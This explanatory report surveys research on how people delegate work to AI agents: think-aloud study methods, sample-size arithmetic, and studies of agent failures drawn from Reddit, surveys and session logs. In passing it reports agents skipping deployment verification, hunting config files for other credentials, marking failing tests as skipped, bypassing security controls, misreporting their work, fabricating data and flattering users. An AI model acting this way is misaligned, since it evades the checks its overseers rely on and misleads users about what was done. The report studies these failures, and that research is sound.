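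When the request named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe, meaning that it did the right thing and nothing more. With the vaguest targets, 8.6% were safe. One example of a vague target is "the old one". Vagueness about the action reduced the share of safe runs less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

The possible damage from a mistake had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through shared or production systems. This means they hardly took into account c from the branches table, so a person has to supply it. Stronger agents may do better, since two of the three models were small, and the experiment varied only how the request described the risk.

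*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks. The agents received either full instructions or instructions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing, for 20,160 runs in all. With full instructions, they completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%.

| What the instruction lacked | Task completed | Constraints kept | Both |
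| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Important context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, the agents mostly left the work unfinished, in some runs because they stopped to ask a question and nobody answered. Missing context also made the agents process about 55% more text, possibly because they were searching for the right inputs. Both problems are fairly easy to notice. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as before but broke the rules almost every time.

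The 4.7% result is weak evidence about everyday requests, because Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents tools that the constraints ruled out, and no agent can knowingly obey a rule it hasn't seen. The contrast with 98.7% is more informative, since the agents nearly always kept to the constraints when the instruction included them. Most of these violations are therefore interface problems under the working definition.

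Ji and colleagues advise users to name the exact target, while Huang and colleagues advise them to state constraints and goals first. In the branches case, "only on my computer" partly identifies the target and also states a constraint.

Adding every requirement to the instruction can backfire, at least with older models. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and put different subsets into prompts. When a prompt contained one requirement, models followed it 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o's rate was only 85.0% with 19 requirements. Today's models are much stronger and may cope with longer lists.

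Many of the requirements didn't need stating, because in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as mentioning visas when a trip is international. Developers don't seem to know which requirements they can leave out, because the models met 65.2% of the requirements in existing prompts without being told. These results favour stating the conditions that a plan brings out, such as what to do with unmerged work, over describing the layout of the final report.

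An estimate of p can also go out of date. When Yang and colleagues moved from one version of a model to another, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated ones. An instruction that worked because the old model happened to meet an unstated requirement may stop working with the new one.

### When the agent divides the task differently

The analysis so far assumes that the agent's work divides into roughly the parts the analyst gave it. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They recorded 48 hired workers and four agent set-ups doing the same 16 tasks, which included data analysis, writing and design, and used a language model to group the clicks, keystrokes and commands into steps.

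At the top level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. One level down, 34.9% of the agents' steps matched those of people who wrote programs for the job, but only 7.1% matched those of people who used ordinary applications. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design.

The agreement at the top levels is somewhat reassuring, but many of the decisions in the branches example are at lower levels. Someone deleting branches by hand might stop at a familiar name, as the choral society's secretary might have done. An agent can write a single command that finds and deletes every match, so nobody looks at the names. This skips operation 3, and the trace contains no error.

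Two lists of steps can also match when the work behind them differs. Wang and colleagues found that the steps they extracted from an agent's record often just restated the instruction. One such step was to extract data from receipts, but the agent had made up the entries. Another agent had trouble getting figures out of the company reports its user had supplied, and searched for reports online instead. These were 2025 agents and newer ones may do this less, but however rarely it happens, a task analysis that includes "read the files" without a plan for unreadable files would miss the problem.

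Unlike the agents, people also went back to the instructions midway through long tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help people clarify what the next step requires before they make a false assumption about it.

Agents sometimes add operations that few analysts would think to list. Another agent in Anthropic's incident log got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Yet another agent, after a check blocked a software deployment, tried again with an option that skips verification. An analyst breaking down "deploy the program" would probably list running the check, and might list what to do if it failed, but would be less likely to list skipping it.

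An instruction can allow for some of this by restricting the result instead of the steps. "Leave the branches on the server exactly as they are" rules out deletion by hand, by script or by a method the analyst never imagined, and the analyst could check compliance by comparing the server's branches before and after. But an agent could obey that instruction and still change the project's settings, which the analyst might not think to forbid until an agent had done it.

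## Running a think-aloud study of people who use agents

A task analysis predicts which decisions will cause trouble, but it can be wrong, and it doesn't show what users notice while an agent works. A researcher can find out with a think-aloud study, in which participants say what they are thinking as they use an agent and the researcher compares their words with what happens on the screen. If the choral society's secretary had taken part in one, she might have said that 412 members sounded about right, or she might not have mentioned the number at all. Either would help explain why she didn't catch the deletions.

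### What people can report about their own thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that how much to trust what people say about their own minds depends on how the researcher obtains the reports. Psychologists had distrusted such reports for much of the twentieth century.

Ericsson and Simon argued that people can directly say aloud whatever they are attending to, because it sits briefly in short-term memory, which holds only a handful of items. People can't report what never reached short-term memory, such as the separate steps of a well-practised skill. If a researcher asks about those steps, the person has to infer an answer and may not realise it. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained many of the inaccurate reports that critics had collected, including those from experiments in which people did no better than outside observers at identifying what had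 influenced their own behaviour.

Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbalisation. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the participant says it. At Level 2, the participant has to put into words something that isn't yet verbal, such as the look of a page. At Level 3, the participant has to do extra thinking to select, explain or infer something. They predicted that Level 1 would leave the task unchanged, that Level 2 would at most slow it down, and that Level 3 could change how people did it.

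The experiments they reviewed mostly agreed. In one, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the talkers took about 50% longer. In another, people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, had to give a reason for each move. They found shorter solutions than people who gave no reasons, and did better on a harder version afterwards, apparently because explaining had made them plan.

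The evidence that explaining changes how people do a task is stronger than the evidence that plain thinking aloud doesn't. One study compared seven people who thought aloud with 64 whom other researchers had tested in silence, and with a group of only seven, it could easily have missed a real difference. In Ericsson's own study of a sliding-tile puzzle, people thinking aloud made more moves on the first few problems than silent participants did, though the two groups also entered their moves in different ways. In most of these experiments the participant made every move, which isn't much like supervising an agent.

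Questions from the researcher are a more serious worry. A participant asked "Did you use X as a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything, so Ericsson and Simon gave more weight to a participant who mentions X unprompted. Participants can also infer from a question what the researcher cares about. After being asked "Did you see that it deleted some contacts?", a participant will probably look out for deletions in the next task.

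### Preparing and running the sessions

A good task contains at least one decision that users are likely to leave open and that would matter if the agent got it wrong. For a study of mailing-list agents, a researcher could recruit the secretaries of small clubs and give each a copy of a realistic list, so that no deletion does real harm. The list might include a paid-up member who never seems to open an email.

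Participants should resemble the people who will use the agent. Someone who has delegated work to agents for a year will have habits that a newcomer lacks, so the researcher should recruit either one kind of user or enough of each to analyse them separately.

Participants can pursue a goal that the researcher assigns or one of their own. With an assigned goal ("keep everyone who has paid this year"), the researcher knows exactly what the agent should have done, but the participant doesn't have to work out what they want. Participants with their own goals have to work that out, and they care more about the result, but the researcher has to ask what they want before the agent starts. That question may lead them to plan more carefully and write a better request than they would at home. As a compromise, the researcher can ask only half of the participants beforehand and compare the two sets of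 requests.

The instruction can be short: "Say whatever goes through your mind as you work. You don't need to explain it to me." A few minutes of practice on an unrelated task helps. When a participant falls silent, the researcher says only "Please keep talking." Ericsson and Simon describe a study of mental multiplication in which the experimenter did this and found no reliable loss of speed, though the study had only one subject.

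During the task, the researcher doesn't ask for reasons, point things out or explain the interface. If the participant asks what a button does, a neutral reply is "What would you do if I weren't here?" The researcher should decide in advance when to step in, for instance when the agent has been frozen for five minutes or is about to email real people. The researcher should also note every intervention.

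Questions about reasons can wait until the task is over. Retrospective reports don't interfere with the work, but people forget, and they may remember their thinking as neater than it was. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that concurrent reports contained more segments and gave more insight into the steps of a decision. After the task, questions about a particular moment ("What were you thinking when this message appeared?") are better than questions about general habits ("How do you check its work?"), which invite people to theorise. A screen recording can help participants remember. It can also show them things they missed the first time, so they should say what they remember before watching it.

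To analyse a session, the researcher lines up the transcript with the screen recording and the agent's trace, divides the talk into short segments and gives each a code. The codes should separate what happened, what the participant believed and how the analyst explains it. If a participant says "It's still thinking" when the agent has frozen, the event is a freeze, the belief is that the agent is still working, and the explanation may be a gulf of evaluation. A second person should code some of the sessions independently, because disagreements often reveal a vaguely defined code.

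### How many participants are enough

Let p be the probability that one session reveals a particular problem. If sessions are independent, the probability that none of n sessions reveals it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| p | 5 participants | 10 participants | 20 participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.31 | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 65% | 88% |
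| 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The value 0.31, from Nielsen and Landauer's *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), is the origin of the popular rule that five users are enough. It is an average over 11 studies, and in six of them experts inspected an interface without any users. The value also varied widely between studies. For an office suite with several programs, it was only 0.12, which means that five participants would find about 47% of the problems. Fifteen people tested that suite and met 145 problems, but 76 of those came up for only one person each, so there were probably many more to find.

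Using an average p also overstates how many problems a study will find when some are much easier to find than others. Suppose half of the problems have a p of 0.52 and half have a p of 0.10. The average is still 0.31, but five participants would find 97% of the easy half and 41% of the hard half, or 69% overall.

How many problems a small study finds also depends on luck in who takes part. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested a system with 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five had found 99% of the problems, and others only 55%. The worst group of ten had found 80%, and the worst group of 20 had found 95%.

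Nielsen (2000) says the formula applies only to comparable people who use a system in fairly similar ways. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* adds that the 85% covers only the more obvious problems, which affect more than a third of users. It also says that anyone who changes the users or the tasks has to start over.

Agents make these conditions harder to meet, because the same request can lead to different actions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that might answer one message with a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend escalation in a third. Participants whose agent never asks the clarifying question can't show whether people have trouble with it.

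Nielsen and Landauer pointed out that a session reveals a problem only if the user runs into it and the experimenter notices. In a study of an agent, the agent must also behave in the troublesome way during the session. Suppose an agent asks for a login in 40% of runs, half of the users who see the request misunderstand it, and the observer notices four out of five misunderstandings. The probability that a single session reveals the problem is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16, and five sessions have a 58% chance of revealing it. If the agent always asked for the login, five sessions would have a 92% chance.

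Random behaviour therefore lowers p, but it doesn't by itself invalidate the formula. The assumption of independence fails when something affects many sessions at once, such as a website that blocks the agent all afternoon or a new version of the model halfway through the study. Participants can also in effect test different tasks because they word their instructions differently, as when one secretary writes "tidy up" and another writes "merge duplicates but don't remove anyone".

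An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. For *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. Vague instructions were part of the cause. When the researchers made the criteria for success explicit, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

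Newer agents give more consistent results. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on a selection of OSWorld tasks. It averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between repetitions. An agent can still reach the same result by different paths, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency of outcome separately from consistency of path. A usability study depends heavily on the path because it determines what the user sees.

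Before recruiting participants, a researcher can run each task a dozen times to learn how often the agent shows the behavior being studied. Alternatively, the researcher can show every participant the same recorded run. This makes their reactions comparable, but it can only test how well people evaluate the agent's work, because their instructions don't affect it.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed four of their own studies, which covered in-car assistants and image tools. They warned that researchers may mistake random system behaviour for an interface flaw, and recommended logging events such as delays and invented facts. Without such a log, an analyst who watches one participant struggle can't tell whether the next would have had the same problem.

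### Thirty-one newcomers try Operator and Manus

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reports a think-aloud study with 31 people who had never used an agent, although most used chatbots daily or several times a week. The participants, 23 men and 8 women, all lived in the United States. They tried two commercial products, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which could each control a web browser on a remote computer. Manus showed a detailed log of its actions beside a live view of that computer, while Operator had a plainer chat window.

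Each participant joined an hour-long video call and attempted two tasks, with 20 minutes for each. Shome and colleagues had three tasks to assign:

- plan a three-day holiday in an unfamiliar city, with flights, accommodation and activities;
- make slides for a ten-minute talk on a topic of the participant's choice;
- decide how to spend an imaginary $2,000 on personal or professional development.

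The researchers chose familiar tasks that people would have feelings about, and checked beforehand that the agents could do them. The interviewer gave no help with the interface unless the product seemed broken, but occasionally asked participants what they thought was happening, what they expected next and how they judged the agent's progress.

Those questions go beyond thinking aloud by Ericsson and Simon's standard. A participant who had no expectation would have to make one up, and might watch the agent more closely from then on. This matters little for a misunderstanding that someone voices in passing, but it means the study can't show how closely people supervise an agent when nobody is questioning them.

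After each task, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that gives a score from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 | Operator higher by 10.8 (0.4 to 21.1) |
| Spending the $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 | Operator higher by 12.9 (−6.8 to 32.6) |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 | Manus higher by 20.8 (5.4 to 36.2) |

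Each average comes from 9 to 13 people, and Shome and colleagues treat the comparisons as descriptive. Only the difference for slides (p = 0.012) would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

Most participants finished their tasks reasonably well. Shome and colleagues identified five barriers from the recordings and interviews, but they don't say how many participants faced each one.

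The first was that the agents didn't behave as people expected. Participants hesitated over their first prompt because they couldn't predict how much work it would set off, and feared the agent would produce something excessive or unnecessary. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling". Some participants typed only the first step, intending to give the next one later, but the agent took that step for the whole task and they felt trapped. Others wrote a very long prompt to stop the agent from doing something they didn't want. One participant thought you had to make sure that the initial prompt "is perfect".

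Some participants also misunderstood a button label. While trying to make slides in Google Slides, Operator repeatedly asked participants to press "Take Over" so that they could sign in and then return control. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "You're throwing the job back at me." Labelling the button "Sign in, then hand back" would probably have prevented this without changing the model, so it is one of the clearest interface problems in the study.

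The second barrier was that the agents acted as if users already trusted them. Some participants didn't want to hand over a Google password. One participant lost confidence because the agent planning his trip never asked whether he wanted one bed or two.

Third, the agents didn't adapt to how people wanted to work. Some participants wanted a say in every slide and others were happy to receive a finished deck, but the agents generally went ahead without consulting them. One participant asked for slides about bats and got many photographs and hardly any text, as if he were already an expert. Several people wanted a pause or stop button. Manus accepted new messages while it worked, but some participants were afraid that sending one would derail it.

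The fourth barrier was the effort of communicating. Some participants wanted regular updates and others wanted only the result, but both groups found the logs hard to read because important steps looked the same as trivial ones. Giving instructions was tiring too. People wanted "better images" but couldn't say what would make an image better, and many preferred to choose their own flights because their preferences about stops, times and frequent-flyer miles depended on one another.

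The last barrier was that the agents judged their own progress and limits poorly. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites that it couldn't control. Manus recommended courses that didn't exist, and the participant who noticed would have preferred it to say that it didn't know. Clearer instructions might have improved the bat slides, but they seem less likely to have stopped Manus from inventing courses.

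Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. When this happened, Operator usually froze without showing an error message. Some participants didn't notice that anything had gone wrong ("I didn't realize it was failing," one said), and others blamed the website, the security settings on their own computer or themselves.

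### High scores, serious barriers

A score of about 68 is usually considered average on the System Usability Scale, so all six averages in the table are respectable and several are excellent. Shome and colleagues think both the scores and the barriers are genuine. Participants saw real value in the agents, may have rated them generously because they were new, and were given deliberately simple tasks. Some praised the agents even when the task had failed.

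The questionnaire also measures how easy a system feels to use, so errors that users don't notice, or blame on themselves, don't lower the score. The money and the holidays were imaginary, so a bad itinerary had no real consequences. Still, the scores did reflect some problems, since Operator's lowest average was for slides, the task in which it kept getting stuck on websites.

Shome and colleagues expect the barriers to compound as people use agents for longer and for more serious work. A one-hour session with newcomers can't test that. Some barriers may shrink instead, because someone who misreads "Take Over" once will probably understand it the next time.

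The study had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show which barriers come from delegating actions. People also struggle to tell a chatbot what they want, and chatbots also invent facts. Shome and colleagues accept this. They claim that familiar difficulties have larger consequences when a vague prompt starts a long series of actions instead of producing a poor answer. That is plausible, but testing whether people find prompting an agent more of a gamble would require randomly assigning the same tasks to an agent and to a chatbot using the same model. The frozen browser and the "Take Over" button need no such comparison, because a chatbot without a browser has neither. The study also didn't compare using the agents with doing the work by hand, so it can't show whether they saved anyone effort.

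OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT Agent, and today's models are far more capable. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on the OSWorld selection, while the human reference score on the full benchmark is 72.4%. Invented courses and endless loops are probably less common now, but better models won't necessarily help when a website blocks bots or a user doesn't want to share a password. The five barriers are still a useful list of things to look for, but the study's scores are for products that people can no longer use in the same form.

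### When the agent does most of the work

In an ordinary usability test, participants act every few seconds and their talk follows their actions. With an agent, they write a request and then wait. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds on an average task from OSWorld. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it took about 15 minutes, and nearly 21 minutes at a higher reasoning setting, enough to use up a whole 20-minute session.

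During a long wait, participants run out of things to say. Reminding them to keep talking may then make the study overestimate how well users supervise agents, because participants who have to say something will watch the agent and describe what it does, when at home they would be making tea or reading the news. Describing events they wouldn't otherwise have attended to is close to Ericsson and Simon's Level 3 verbalization.

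It makes more sense to ask participants to think aloud when they write the request, when the agent interrupts them, and when they check the result. In between, they can do as they like, and the researcher can note when they look at the agent's window or away from it. Silence during the wait is also informative, as long as nobody has told them to keep talking.

Failures that participants don't notice are harder to deal with, because people can't voice a problem they haven't seen. If the club secretaries all read "sent to 412 members" and said they were satisfied, a transcript of their words would show no problem. Surveys have the same weakness. The one in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), for example, asks people to describe a time when something went wrong.

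The researcher therefore needs to establish independently what the agent did, by reading its trace and comparing the mailing list before and after. Before revealing any of this, the researcher can ask the participant what the agent changed and how sure they are that nobody is missing from the list. The researcher can lay out the comparison in Suchman's four columns, adding a fifth for what the participant said.

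Suppose the agent deletes contacts in eight of ten sessions. Two participants object, three see the deletions and approve, and three believe everyone is still on the list. Only the last three have clearly failed to evaluate what happened. The three who approved may have wanted a shorter list, or may not have thought about members who have paid but never open their emails. To find out which, the researcher can show them the names of the deleted contacts.

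## Collecting failures from everyday use

A laboratory session lets a researcher watch a failure closely, but the researcher usually chooses the task and little depends on the result. In everyday use, people give agents their own work for months, which can reveal failures too rare to turn up in an hour-long session. Researchers can collect failures from everyday use by reading users' public posts, surveying users, or analysing session logs, which store the messages and traces of real work.

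Each source would capture a different part of the choral society incident. If the secretary complained on a forum about her lost contacts, the post would describe what she thought went wrong, but probably not her exact request or the agent's steps. She could report the incident in a survey even if she never posted about it, provided she remembered it or recognised it in a description. A log would contain her request and the deletions, but not the member's complaint a week later, unless she told the agent about it.

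### What people complain about on Reddit

*Babysitting AI Agents*, an October 2026 study by Shravika Mittal and colleagues, combines public posts with a survey. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect. They left out general complaints, service outages and pure capability failures, such as an agent being unable to solve a coding problem.

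The researchers began with 120 posts that described failures, 15 from each community, and sorted them into draft categories. A language model then searched larger and larger samples for failures that the draft didn't cover, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories. The finished taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. A classifier using GPT-5.1 applied it to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

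| Group | Share of failures | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%); using far more time or money than the task warrants (9.1%); stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%); departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%); making an unexpected plan (1.8%); failing to adapt when circumstances change (0.5%) |
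| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its own actions (10.3%), the state of its environment (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Doing unrequested work (7.5%); taking a serious step without asking (4.2%); bypassing a security control (1.3%); asking needlessly (1.2%); leaving its assigned role (0.8%); delegating too much to other agents (0.6%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%); agreeing with the user against the evidence (1.4%); excessive flattery or apology (1.3%); grading its own work too generously (0.5%) |
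| Exposure of information | 2.5% | One category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | One category |

One user described an extreme case of an agent continuing without making progress, in which it apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Another type of failure, deceptive optimisation, is close to specification gaming. For example, one agent was told to make failing tests pass and instead marked them to be skipped.

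The classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66, so about 95% of the labels it assigned were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of the labels that human annotators thought should apply. Mittal and colleagues accepted the low recall to get high precision. The true recall may be lower still, because the classifier had already tagged 70 of the 95 test posts. The other 25 were random, and since the classifier tagged fewer than 3% of all posts, they probably contained one failure at most. The test therefore provided little evidence about posts in which the classifier missed a failure altogether.

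These are shares of complaints, and people are more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating. Two communities, r/LocalLLaMA and r/ClaudeAI, supplied more than half of the posts. Mittal and colleagues looked for communities devoted to writing or administrative work but found only small, inactive ones, so coding dominates the collection. Complaints about termination and resources were most common in the communities where people run models on their own computers, possibly because these set-ups are less stable. The largest category might have been different if more office workers had posted.

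Over the 18 months, the share of adherence failures fell from 31.43% to 20.65%, while the share of termination and resource failures rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so users give them larger tasks, which leave more room for waste.

### What users remember and what they recognise

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced agent users, 45% of them software engineers and 32% researchers. They first asked each participant to describe a time an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories.

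Each participant then read one scenario of about 150 words, based on Reddit reports, for each of five categories. They said whether they had experienced the failure and rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again. With these prompts, every category was recognised by at least one participant. Excessive flattery or apology had been experienced by 13 of 16 people, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

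Mittal and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Rho was −0.060 between how often participants recalled a category and how many had experienced it, and 0.031 between a category's frequency on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. Mittal and colleagues conclude that Reddit is useful for discovering kinds of failure but not for estimating how common they are.

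That advice is sensible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters. For example, 11 of 17 had experienced an agent continuing without making progress, so the true share among similar users could plausibly be from 41% to 83%. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, and with only 23 categories, a real correlation of about 0.4 could easily go undetected.

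The survey's opening question asked people to recall one story, which favours memorable failures. The later questions asked whether they had ever experienced a failure, so daily flattery counted the same as flattery once a year. The scenarios may also have inflated the results, because a believable scenario, like the leading questions that worried Ericsson and Simon, may lead someone with no real case in mind to answer "yes, that's happened to me".

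Participants judged the more severe categories to be harder to notice (rho = −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control the most severe, with an estimated average of 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposure of information at 4.14. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this pattern. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe and 0.48 points easier to notice than people who only found it plausible. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated security bypasses had experienced one, and only 1 of the 14 who rated exposure of information had experienced it.

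Surveys, like think-aloud transcripts, leave out failures that users don't notice, so security bypasses may be more common than these answers suggest. If the participants were right about which failures are hard to notice, self-reports will tend to miss the most serious ones.

Mittal and colleagues also measured how much research exists on each category by counting papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar items. The more participants had experienced a failure, the less developed the research on it tended to be (rho = −0.46). Only 20 of the 214 items they found studied agents working on a user's behalf. They don't think research priorities should depend only on how often failures occur, since a rare leak of private data can do great harm.

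### Counting users' corrections

Session logs contain the user's own words and don't depend on anyone's memory. Several 2026 studies use them to count how often programmers correct their coding agents, and the counts differ enormously.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who chose to share their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in about 46% of their prompts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, and found 16,118 episodes of what it calls misalignment. The rate was about 5 episodes per 100 user turns in command-line tools and 13 per 100 in code editors.

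Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Baumann and colleagues included prompts in which the user supplied missing information or changed their mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead". Tang and colleagues required quoted evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or intended, and a second check discarded 46% of the candidates a language model had extracted. Tang and colleagues could also treat several complaints about one problem as a single episode. The comparison is also uncertain because Baumann and colleagues' classifier matched human judgement on whether a prompt was pushback only 79% of the time.

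The 46% is better understood as a measure of how often users steer an agent. Most of these sessions went reasonably well. A language model rated their success, and 87.5% scored at least 50 out of 100. The rate of pushback also stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, while models improved.

Some corrections state a requirement for the first time. *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of 11,579 sessions in code editors, found that developers often introduced new constraints while correcting an agent or describing what was broken. About a third of their messages were 50 characters or shorter. If the choral society's secretary had seen the agent's first few deletions and typed "not the paid-up ones!", a log study might have counted that as a correction, even though the agent hadn't disobeyed her.

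Interruptions are ambiguous too. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, so they had more reason to step in midway, and their higher rate doesn't mean that the agent served them worse. When Claude classified the reasons for interrupting, it attributed 32% of interruptions to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users having received enough help.

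The failures in the logs also differ in kind from those on Reddit.

| Kind of failure | Share of Reddit failures | Share of logged episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 13.0% | 38.3% |
| Misreporting its own work | 10.3% | 22.6% |
| Doing unrequested work | 7.5% | 10.2% |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | No separate category |
| Misreading what the user wanted | No separate category | 27.0% |
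| Writing faulty code | Excluded | 17.8% |

The logged episodes come from Tang and colleagues, who could give one episode several labels, so the labels' shares add up to more than 100%. The categories don't match exactly either. Still, a developer will naturally tell an agent that it broke an instruction, whereas someone whose agent has run all night may stop it without saying anything to it and complain about the bill on Reddit.

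Tang and colleagues found that episodes became rarer per user turn between February 2025 and April 2026, but that violations of explicit constraints made up a growing share of them. On Reddit, the share of adherence failures fell. These trends can both be true, because a share depends on everything else in the total. If constraint violations fall from 40 out of 100 episodes to 30 out of 60, their share rises from 40% to 50% even though there are fewer of them. In the logs, faulty code and wrong diagnoses of technical problems made up a shrinking share, which pushed other shares up. Mittal and colleagues excluded pure capability failures, and the growing number of complaints about wasted time and money pushed the adherence share down. The number of constraint violations per user turn would better show whether agents are becoming more obedient.

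Most logged failures were much less dramatic than the incidents that reach the press. In 90.50% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history. These figures are approximate, since the language model that labelled severity agreed with the experts in only 64% of test cases.

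### Failures that nobody corrects

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer objected to it, so the study excluded mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained. Among the 9.33% of episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% needed the developer to push back before the agent fixed the problem. Because of that exclusion, this figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own errors.

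Developers who repair the code themselves without telling the agent also leave no correction in the log. Baumann and colleagues' collection may miss sessions where the result was so bad that the programmer abandoned it, because the logging tool saves a session only when the programmer commits code to the project. The programmers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions came from the logging company's own project.

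Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how often users leave failures unmentioned. They had a language model assess 100,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It flagged a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In most of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible.

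Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most remained invisible. That last result is weak evidence about users, because none of them saw the new answers. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which may be the more useful finding for agents. Programmers can see code break when they run it, so their corrections probably miss fewer failures than those of someone managing a mailing list.

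Researchers can look for failures without waiting for users to complain. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce (2026) had a model compare what agents told their users with what the traces showed. It found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions it examined. This method can catch a false report that the user believed, but only if the trace contains evidence against it.

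An agent can fail a user even when neither its output nor its report contains an error. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes "delegation regret", in which a user understands what the agent did and accepts that the agent did it well, but wishes it hadn't acted without permission. In the paper's study of 20 people using a general-purpose agent, 15 wanted better previews of its actions. Checking the finished work would miss this kind of failure, and so would reading a log in which the user says thank you and moves on.

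### Why the cause remains uncertain

Tang and colleagues attributed 36.49% of episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction and 15.36% to an underspecified instruction. They couldn't determine the cause in 26.85%. The unfollowed instructions can look like alignment problems, and the underspecified ones like interface problems.

However, failure to follow an instruction was the category for cases that no more specific cause explained. Suppose the secretary's agent deletes members after she has written "Don't remove anyone." It may have lost track of the instruction during a long session, understood it but put tidying first, or used a command without realising that it would delete contacts. The conversation could look the same in all three cases. Tang and colleagues' two human experts gave the same cause labels only 65% of the time, and the language model matched their agreed answer in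 72% of cases. For inaccurate reports by agents, the model left the cause undetermined almost half the time.

Public posts contain even less evidence about causes, because they usually leave out the full instruction and the trace. A user who writes "I told it not to" may remember the instruction as clearer than it was. Surveys can show what users would do about a failure, but that doesn't establish its cause. Among Mittal and colleagues' participants who had experienced a failure, changing the instruction made up 36% of the long-term remedies they described, more than any other remedy. Users can edit a prompt but can't retrain a model, so they might choose this remedy even when the instruction wasn't at fault.

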